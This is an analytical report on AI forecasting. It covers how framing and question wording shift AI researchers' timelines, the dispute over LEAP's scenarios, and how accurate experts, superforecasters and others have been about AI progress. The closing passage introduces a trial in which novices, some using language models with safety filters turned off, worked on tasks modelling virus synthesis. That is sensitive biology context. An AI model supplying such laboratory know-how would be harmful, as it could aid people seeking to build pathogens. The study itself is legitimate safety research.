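The two replications' intervals for the effect of time overlap slightly, so their results are not clearly inconsistent. Sánchez and colleagues may have found a larger effect because they made everyone imagine the date for a full minute and excluded people who got it wrong. Even an effect that large would probably not change AI forecasts much. Suppose that an increase of one standard deviation in abstraction lowered probabilities by half a standard deviation, and that experts' forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. (Both assumptions are invented, and the first seems generous.) A distant date would then lower the average forecast by 2.8 points with the effect from Sánchez and colleagues, or 0.8 points with the one from Calderon and colleagues. Soderberg and colleagues found that the length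 of the time gap matters, so comparing 2030 with 2050 could give a different result from comparing tomorrow with next year.

Neither replication tested the second link, from abstraction to probability, which Wakslak and Trope studied. In their likelihood experiment, Calderon and colleagues varied how likely something was and measured how abstractly people described it, the reverse of Wakslak and Trope's design. Wakslak and Trope's result could therefore still hold, but their explanation for it is now weaker, because it is hard to see why abstraction would make an event seem unlikely if people don't picture unlikely events more abstractly.

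Exercises aimed directly at construal can still change how people think, even though the effects of distance are weak. In the pooled checks in *Remembering Social Events*, such exercises clearly affected how people responded to the exercise itself ($d$ = 0.68, interval 0.38 to 0.99). The same experiments found no effect on how accurately people answered factual questions about an event they had witnessed.

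### A test against official statistics

No published trial appears to have scored AI experts' forecasts after a construal exercise, and none of the studies here shows that such exercises make AI forecasts more accurate. Lermer and colleagues measured the accuracy of estimates of existing risks. They asked 93 students and alumni of a Bavarian university how likely a person in Germany was to die within a year from causes such as flu, a heart attack or a traffic accident, and compared the answers with official statistics.

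People who had named examples gave higher estimates than people who had named categories. All groups overestimated the rarest causes of death (probability of 1 in 100,000 or less), and the abstract group came closest to the statistics. People generally underestimated common causes (about 1 in 1,000 or more), and the concrete group came closest. The effect was weaker in a second study, in which 115 people estimated their own risks.

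The concrete exercise raised estimates for both rare and common causes, so it improved only the estimates that had been too low. Adding ten percentage points to every AI forecast would have a similar effect. Lermer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the right exercise can make estimates more accurate.

The third study is the most relevant to experts, because its participants were 85 risk managers at a reinsurance company. Their estimates didn't differ between the abstract and concrete exercises. Lermer and colleagues decided that the abstract exercise had failed and left that group out of the accuracy comparison. Many managers said afterwards that the word task had puzzled them, and their puzzlement may have made them think harder about details. Alternatively, people who work with risks every day may be less susceptible to such exercises.

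Managers who did no exercise estimated almost all of the rarest risks correctly. Those who did the concrete exercise overestimated all of the rarest risks, though their estimates of the common risks were more accurate. A survey organiser could use such an exercise well only if they knew beforehand which AI milestones experts underestimate, and in that case they could correct the forecasts directly.

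## How question wording changes AI experts' timelines

Unlike construal exercises, question wording has been tested on AI researchers, in surveys that randomly gave them different versions of the same question. The effects are large. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, asking for dates instead of probabilities changed the forecast date for human-level AI by 17 years. By comparison, the forecast moved 13 years closer between their 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

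### Asking for a date or a probability

In the fixed-years framing, researchers estimate how likely a milestone is to arrive within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they estimate how many years it will be until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Each set of answers gives three points on a curve showing how the probability of arrival rises over time. A forecaster with a settled view should give answers that fit the same curve under both framings.

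Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one framing for the whole survey. They fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers that rises from zero towards 100%, to each person's three answers. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw 2023 answers. When asked for dates, a researcher who gave the median answer to every question about machines that can do all human tasks would answer 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with a shape parameter of 1.5 and a median of 20 years comes within three years of each answer. The table compares that curve with the probabilities the same researcher would state directly.

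| Years after the survey | Stated probability (fixed years) | Probability implied by the stated dates (fixed probabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 24% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 81% |

(The last column is arithmetic on the fitted curve. In the survey, the two sets of answers came from different people.)

Researchers give the milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years under one framing and within 40 under the other. Grace and colleagues' own method gives 17 and 34 years, also a twofold difference. Even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so researchers' expectations did shift between the surveys.

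Earlier surveys found a gap in the same direction. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that in a 2016 survey and its preparatory tests, both AI experts and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. Grace and colleagues found the same for 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a slightly easier milestone, machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Asking for years at fixed probabilities made timelines 57% shorter, which would turn 40 years into about 17. In a statistical model that included both the framing and the researchers' backgrounds, only the framing significantly predicted their timelines.

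The gap also appears for narrower milestones. Adamczewski found that the median researcher in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that retail sales jobs would be automated by 2043. In the other group, about 85% of researchers put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

None of these surveys tested why the gap occurs. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% presupposes that it will, which leaves a sceptic without a natural answer. Another is anchoring, since someone with no firm view may give middling probabilities for whatever years the question offers. Researchers could test for anchoring by asking one group about 10, 20 and 40 years and another about 20, 40 and 80, then comparing the answers for 20 and 40.

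### All tasks or all occupations

The same surveys contain a second, even larger gap, between forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and forecasts of "full automation of labor". Some researchers were asked about the first and others about the second. Grace and colleagues define HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They define an occupation as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". For both questions, they tell respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

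AI Impacts published a fourth survey in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covered 1,580 respondents, and the researchers still can't explain the gap. The last row below uses Portfolio's figures, and the other rows use figures from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
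|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation seems to be either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. If the two milestones are the same, the gap between their forecasts comes entirely from the wording. Grace and colleagues don't know whether it does. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected, and the questions also differed in other ways.

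One difference, which probably explains little of the gap, is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". In the fixed-years framing, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. A person who gave both answers, considered the milestones identical, and thought that a disruption would prevent either would have to put the chance of 20 years without a major disruption at only about 7%.

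The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents asked about occupations gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. Respondents asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have pictured more typical work. A survey could measure the effect of the preliminary questions by dropping them for half the respondents.

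Some respondents may also have confused feasibility with adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations forecast as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the definition rules this out. If these reviewers read it that way, busy respondents may have too.

The date for all occupations is also less reliable than it looks. In the fixed-years framing, respondents considered dates no more than 50 years away, and the median chance they gave of full automation by then was 10%. For most of them, the 50% date is therefore extrapolated from the fitted curve. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the chance of full automation didn't reach 80% until 2843.

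People usually hear about the tasks question. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. The date for tasks may be the better estimate, since Hanson's question about how far each subfield has come gave a similar wait in 2023 (19 years), but two similar judgments by the same researchers are weak evidence of accuracy.

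### Percentages and "1 in X"

A much larger wording effect appeared in a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study of existential risk, cited in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025). When people gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

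The experiment changed both the format and the examples. One example, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods (2025), was a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Respondents might have given tiny probabilities because of the format, or because the examples led them to compare extinction with freak accidents.

AI Impacts doubts that researchers who put the chance of extinction at 5% mean something minuscule. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI also give extinction probabilities similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers, even though one would expect them to have seen comparisons with other rare events and lowered their estimates. AI Impacts knows of only one study in which such comparisons lowered estimates, and argues that even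 if others confirm the effect, the lower numbers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable.

This effect matters little for most forecasts of AI milestones. Probabilities near 50% are easy to express either as percentages or as "1 in X" odds. Answering 5% rather than 1 in 15 million also barely changes a Brier score. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.0025 and practically zero, compared with 0.09 and 0.25 for the 30% and 50% in the first table. The format could still matter for milestones that experts consider almost impossible, such as the automation of all occupations within ten years, for which the median answer was 0%.

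### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Bouchard mainly criticized LEAP's question about whether AI progress would be slow, moderate or rapid by the end of 2030. The lowest option was "slow", and in that scenario AI could already do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, book a week's family holiday, and make a song as good as a record label's. Bouchard called this nearly AGI and argued that presenting it as the minimum could anchor panelists on fast progress. She would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly.

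One of the LEAP report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it. The author thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The author added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some people had objected that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

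Both readings of the slow scenario were possible in late 2025. The software part now looks less demanding because Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, though those tasks are tidier than most freelance work.

The phrase "best matching" clarifies where a stagnation forecast belongs, but it doesn't prevent anchoring, which can affect even people who understand the question. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the answers showed no sign of a large effect. The average expert gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most panelists apparently didn't think it would be hard to exceed. Bouchard replied that nobody can tell from answers to one version of a question how another version would have changed them. She is right, but for the same reason her charge remains unproven.

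A simple randomised test would show half the panel the existing scenarios and the other half the same scenarios plus "stagnation". If wording had no effect, "stagnation" and "slow" together would get about the same share as "slow" alone does now. If their combined share were much higher, either the original choice of scenarios had been pushing forecasts upwards or the extra option had drawn attention to stagnation, as in the unpacking studies. The report's author said that LEAP was already testing framing and would publish more about the tests.

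The institute revised its report, which had given a 23% chance of rapid progress, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The new description is accurate, but nobody can tell which question panelists thought they were answering. One of the forecasters later admitted that he had misread the question.

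The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* works through a similar case. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the weighted average, about 35%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, which also differs from the expert's 23% probability of rapid progress.

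The institute's defence is that it can score a forecast about the panel, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed. *Explaining a subtle but important error* proposes that the institute ask a question about the panel that it can score and also ask for the expert's own probability.

### Which wording is more accurate

The experiments show that wording changes forecasts, but not which wording makes them more accurate. Machines can't yet do every task better and more cheaply than people, so there is no arrival date to check the forecasts against. AI Impacts says it doesn't know whether asking about fixed years or fixed probabilities gives more reliable answers.

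Shorter-term milestones could help show which framing produces more accurate forecasts. The 2023 survey asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and replicating a machine learning paper. Each received around 250 forecasts, split between the two framings, so researchers can compare the framings' accuracy as the tasks become feasible. The ten-year questions in the 2016 survey came due in mid-2026, and to score them, researchers need only judge which milestones AI had reached by then.

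Such a comparison would favor the fixed-probabilities framing whenever AI advances quickly, because that framing always predicts earlier arrival. In the first table, it gives a 24% chance of arrival within ten years, while the other framing gives 10%. If every milestone had those probabilities, fixed probabilities would get the better Brier score whenever more than 17% of the milestones arrived within ten years. A fair comparison would therefore also check how well each framing separated the milestones that arrived from those that didn't. The framing that did better at ten years also might not do better at forty, where the two differ more.

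### Asking both ways

Until then, a survey organiser can ask both ways and publish both answers. The median answers from 2023 give very different 50% dates:

| Milestone | Researchers asked for dates | Researchers asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2043 | 2063 |
| All occupations | 2093 | None by 2073, when the median chance is 10% |

Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, because he expects readers to remember one number anyway and to choose whichever suits them if the survey doesn't supply it. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends reporting those two dates instead of a single 50% date, along with how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and a quarter gave more than 60%.

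He has only moderate confidence in pooling the results, and there is a good case against it. If researchers understood "all tasks" and "all occupations" as different milestones, the pooled curve describes neither. If they understood them as the same milestone, the pooled range makes unstable answers look like ordinary uncertainty about the future. Reporting the four results separately avoids both problems, though they are harder to quote. Grace and colleagues already pool answers to the fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, which is easier to justify because both framings define the milestone the same way.

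With a small panel, an organiser could also ask each expert both questions. The large surveys avoided this to prevent confusion, and their respondents entered numbers without seeing the curves fitted to them. An expert who says a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, but later gives 30% for the same period, could compare the two curves and decide which answer to change. Nobody has measured whether forecasts revised in this way are more accurate.

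## How accurate experts and superforecasters have been about AI progress

Enough forecasts of AI progress have now resolved to compare AI experts with superforecasters, who tend to start from base rates. The experts have usually been more accurate on AI questions, although both groups have mostly underestimated progress. It is less clear whether the experts' knowledge of AI explains the difference.

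### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered the same forecasting questions on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in four stages from June to October 2022, and rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

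By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. For four AI results, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
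| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Giving a low probability to something that then happens isn't always a mistake. If these figures are the chances each group gave to progress at least this fast, a well-calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many questions, because results would be above its median forecast as often as below it. It seems fairer to leave out the question of when AI will win Olympiad gold, since it can be answered early only if AI wins early.

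On the three benchmarks alone, the experts average 30% and the superforecasters 12%. If the three results were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would average 30% or less about one time in eight, and 12% or less about one time in a hundred. If all three results depended only on the overall speed of AI progress, the chances would be 30% and 12%. The superforecasters' record is therefore harder to attribute to bad luck than the experts', but three related benchmarks are too few to rule out luck for either group. Adding 18 percentage points to every superforecaster's answer would also have closed the gap between the two averages without requiring any knowledge of AI.

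Sarma and colleagues describe similar results from an earlier set of benchmark forecasts, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first, including on the MATH benchmark. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated it. The researchers may have better understood why the first forecasts failed, or may just have followed AI news more closely.

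### Near-parity across all subjects

Experts led on AI, but across the tournament's full set of 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If individual scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the most accurate group would have beaten a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time.

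Forecasts about climate technology help explain how this could happen. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

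The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. People who spend their careers on a technology may expect the most from it. That would make their forecasts more accurate when the field speeds up and less accurate when it stalls, regardless of how much they know.

Experts and superforecasters both showed skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two rules that need no judgment, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. The rules' overall success is weak evidence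 of how well they predict AI progress, since a forecast of no change on MATH or MMLU would have been badly wrong.

### What pooling adds

Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants, over five times the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

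Pooling works because some people err high where others err low. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two forecasters' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $N$ forecasts then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

If forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, averaging 100 forecasts cuts the typical error to a tenth of an individual's. If the correlation is 0.5, the error falls only to about 71% of an individual's, and adding more people barely helps. Medians behave similarly. On AI, most participants erred in the same direction. Any reasonable combination of the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities for the MATH result would have been between 9.3% and 21.4%.

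Pooling AI forecasts is therefore still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and the gain across subjects was large, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares.

### Researchers' forecasts from 2016 and 2022

In Katja Grace's 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared their median dates with what AI had done by 2023 and concluded that six milestones had come early and six late. The medians were exactly right for the essay (2023) and for playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker (2019). Only one milestone fell outside the researchers' 90% interval, because AI still hadn't beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

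Alexander calls this kind of grading "hard and subjective", and his tables show why. By the dates in the table for 2016, at least eight milestones were late, including five whose date had passed without AI reaching them. In the same table, he counts two others as early successes: transcribing accented speech as well as a person, and building a 3D scene from a video. His table for the 2022 survey lists both as still open. Without those two, four milestones were early and eight were late, so the researchers would look somewhat too optimistic instead of perfectly balanced.

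A separate scoring of the 2016 survey gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. That looks barely better than the 0.25 someone gets by saying 50% every time, but the survey didn't allow that answer. It asked for the dates by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. If a coin toss decided whether each milestone had arrived by each date, forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% would score

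$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.9^2+0.1^2}{2}+0.5^2+\frac{0.1^2+0.9^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.36.$$

The researchers' forecasts did better than randomised forecasts, which scored 0.31 in one simulation. They also did better than they would have if every predicted wait for a milestone had been lengthened (0.26) or shortened (0.29) by a factor of 1.5. By this measure, the researchers had some skill and no obvious bias, but the scores depend on disputed judgments about which milestones AI had reached.

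When Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same questions, the forecasts were much less accurate. Most respondents were new, but she drew them from the same population, researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Alexander counts nine milestones that arrived before the median date, eight of them outside the 90% interval, and none that arrived late. Some had already been reached when the survey was run. For example, the researchers forecast the World Series of Poker milestone for 2027, although an AI system had beaten champion players in 2019. ChatGPT achieved five more three months after the survey, although the median forecasts had put them four to ten years away.

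The good result in 2016 may therefore have owed a lot to timing. All six of the early milestones in Alexander's table had a median date of 2026, exactly ten years after the survey, as did nine that were still open. In 2022, half of the 32 medians were exactly five years away. Alexander suspects that researchers give whatever number of years sounds reasonable for a hard but feasible problem, regardless of when they are asked. That habit alone would have moved their dates six years later between the surveys, while keeping their earlier views would have left the dates unchanged. The median change was three years.

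The order in which milestones arrived is a better test of researchers' knowledge, because a general acceleration in AI progress can't explain errors in the order they predicted. Alexander finds a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon researchers expected AI to master tasks and how soon it did. In both surveys, Angry Birds was among the tasks researchers expected AI to master soonest.

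The 2023 grading also left out forecasts that were far from due, including those for when AI would prove theorems as difficult as those in top mathematics journals. In 2016, the researchers' median forecast for this was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that both dates were much too late.

### One year ahead

The forecasts for 2025 in AI Digest's survey were much more accurate on benchmarks. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the 421 forecasters, and the starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model. The last column is the median forecaster's expected rise divided by the actual rise.

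| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

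On every benchmark, the median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change. It was nearly exact on two, though the RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3%, and correcting it to 72.6% doubled the forecasters' error.

Among respondents who explained their answers, many called Cybench hard and didn't extend the trend in its scores. Others expected companies to hold back high Cybench scores that might alarm the public. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start climbing. This outside view, based on earlier benchmarks, led them to forecast too high a score in this case.

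Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. However, the forecasters weren't too cautious about everything to do with AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

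Several differences could explain why the benchmark forecasts were so much better than the XPT's. The AI Digest forecasters were predicting one year ahead, whereas XPT participants had to predict the Olympiad result more than two and a half years ahead. The AI Digest forecasters also knew about ChatGPT and models that reason at length. Many could see o3's scores, although some worked from older figures because the organisers updated the survey several weeks after its release.

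The participants were also different. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter. Of the respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These early expectations may not explain the group's accuracy, since respondents who expected the milestone by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. However, this comparison is limited to an unusual group, 90% of whom expected the milestone by 2040.

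Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors report had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, came third out of 421 entrants. Her close knowledge of AI may have been more useful over one year than over thirty. Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top in forecasting contests, came 14th, and his general skill seems to have carried over to AI. But with so many entrants and so few questions, luck must have strongly affected the ranking.

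### LEAP and Todd's comparison

In late 2025, the LEAP survey asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%. By either figure, AI reached the median expert's 2030 forecast about five years early.

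Panelists may have underestimated AI's capability by less than they underestimated its score. A reader of the institute's post points out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems (20%) between them. If GPT-5.2 had a fixed chance of solving any problem of this kind, five successes out of 15 would be consistent with a chance anywhere from about 12% to 62%. But LEAP's question is about the best score, so a lucky run still counts. Panelists who considered this would have raised their forecasts, even without expecting AI to be more capable.

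The forecast of METR's 80% time horizon failed partly because LEAP's baseline of 1.5 hours was outdated before the survey closed. Todd writes that most forecasters expected 3 hours by the end of the year, a level AI had already reached in April.

The panel's forecasts were low even for someone who knew only the baseline. If 80% horizons double as quickly as METR's 50% horizons, an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would grow to 3.7 hours by the end of December at the slower doubling time of 196 days, or 5.8 hours at 131 days. Todd forecast 6 hours, which he thinks is on track. In this case, extending a measured trend would have improved on the panel's typical answer.

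Todd then ranks groups by their accuracy over the past 18 months. In his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, known for predicting fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

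The ranking of company leaders is the least certain part. Panelists have to answer every question on a list, while executives choose what to predict and when, often in terms that can't be scored. Todd suggests that events they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. At 18 months, progress would be a third as fast as predicted, a larger error than *AI 2027* made overall.

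Todd also praises Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's success in mathematics, but Todd found this prediction after it had come true. If twenty prominent people each make a different bold prediction with a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will be right. Schmidt's single success therefore can't show that he had good reasons for his prediction, though he may have had them.

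Todd also scores his own forecasts, perhaps too harshly. Of his five LEAP forecasts, three had results within his stated intervals and two were much too low. LEAP asks panelists for their 25th and 75th percentiles. If he used those as his intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect about half of the results to fall inside them, and three is as close to half as possible with five forecasts.

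The size of his misses also depends on the forecast dates and LEAP's rules. He says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, while AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But LEAP asked about the starts of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so his 32% may have been for the start of 2026, which would make it only eight points too low. The 94% might also come from the corrected version of the test, which LEAP's rules exclude.

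Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. He calls this forecast "woefully off" because OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems in September 2026. The median researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, which was almost three decades too late if the proof holds up. But if Todd was answering LEAP's question, his 7% may still score well, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year waiting period rules out recognition by the end of 2027.

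Todd's explanation of his errors may be more useful than the ranking. In early 2025, he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal amounts. When a score grows exponentially, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects it to go only from 10% to 12% in that time is forecasting a sharp slowdown. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both habits at the end of 2025. This is his own account, and higher forecasts tended to be more accurate over that period anyway, but the habits are specific enough to test.

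### Groups differ in more than method

The superforecasters' low forecasts are not clear evidence that base rates failed, because nobody assigned forecasting methods to the groups in any of these comparisons. A superforecaster who gave the MATH result 9.3% may have started from the usual pace of technological progress, but could also have extended an old trend in MATH scores, been unaware of recent research, or distrusted claims about AI in general. Experts could have used base rates too.

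The groups also came from different communities. Readers' comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote the tournament report as saying that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters reported having attended an effective altruism meetup. Many in that movement expect rapid AI progress. The experts who stayed may also have been unusually interested in the subject, since 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes the effect of knowing about AI with the effect of belonging to a community that already expected rapid progress.

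Superforecasters in the XPT also lacked one of their usual advantages, the chance to keep updating their forecasts. In the tournaments where they made their names, they could revise a forecast until the question closed, but in the XPT they couldn't react to ChatGPT or anything that came after it. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, argues that discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work. It was objecting to a different comparison, between AI systems and superforecasters who had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers in 2024. Only the point about updating, which matters a good deal, applies to the XPT, because participants there had months of discussion.

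Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument, with incentives to share the best reasons, didn't materially change either group's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

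Near-term questions are a poor way to settle whether forecasters should take the inside or the outside view. According to one reader's comment, the arguments between the people most and least worried about AI were largely about this choice. Yet the two sides agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two methods give nearly the same forecasts for the next few years, the results can't show which is better. The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

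A fixed rule is a cleaner benchmark for forecasters because its method is known exactly. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The platform's combined forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records, beat Laplace's rule of succession by 0.88 points on the AI questions and 1.25 points on all questions, so its advantage on AI was about 70% as large. Skilled forecasters evidently improve on a base rate even for AI, though by less than they usually do. The AI questions may also have been harder, and few people would recommend Laplace's rule as more than a starting point.

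More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor. If he doesn't, their scores will be 0.0001 and 0.008, a difference almost too small to separate the two groups on accuracy.

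## Forecasts of what AI changes in practice

Experts and superforecasters mostly underestimated AI's benchmark scores. But when forecasters predicted the results of two randomised trials that measured how much AI helped people with practical work, they generally expected AI to help more than it did.

AI reaches a capability milestone when a system gets a certain score or does a stated task. An effect milestone depends on what people achieve with AI, so it also depends on how well they use it, what else their work involves, and how they would have done without it. For example, OpenAI's o3 reached a capability milestone in early 2025 when it outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a co-author's reflections on one of the trials (METR, 2026). It was still unknown whether beginners with o3 could do laboratory work that beginners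 without it couldn't.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

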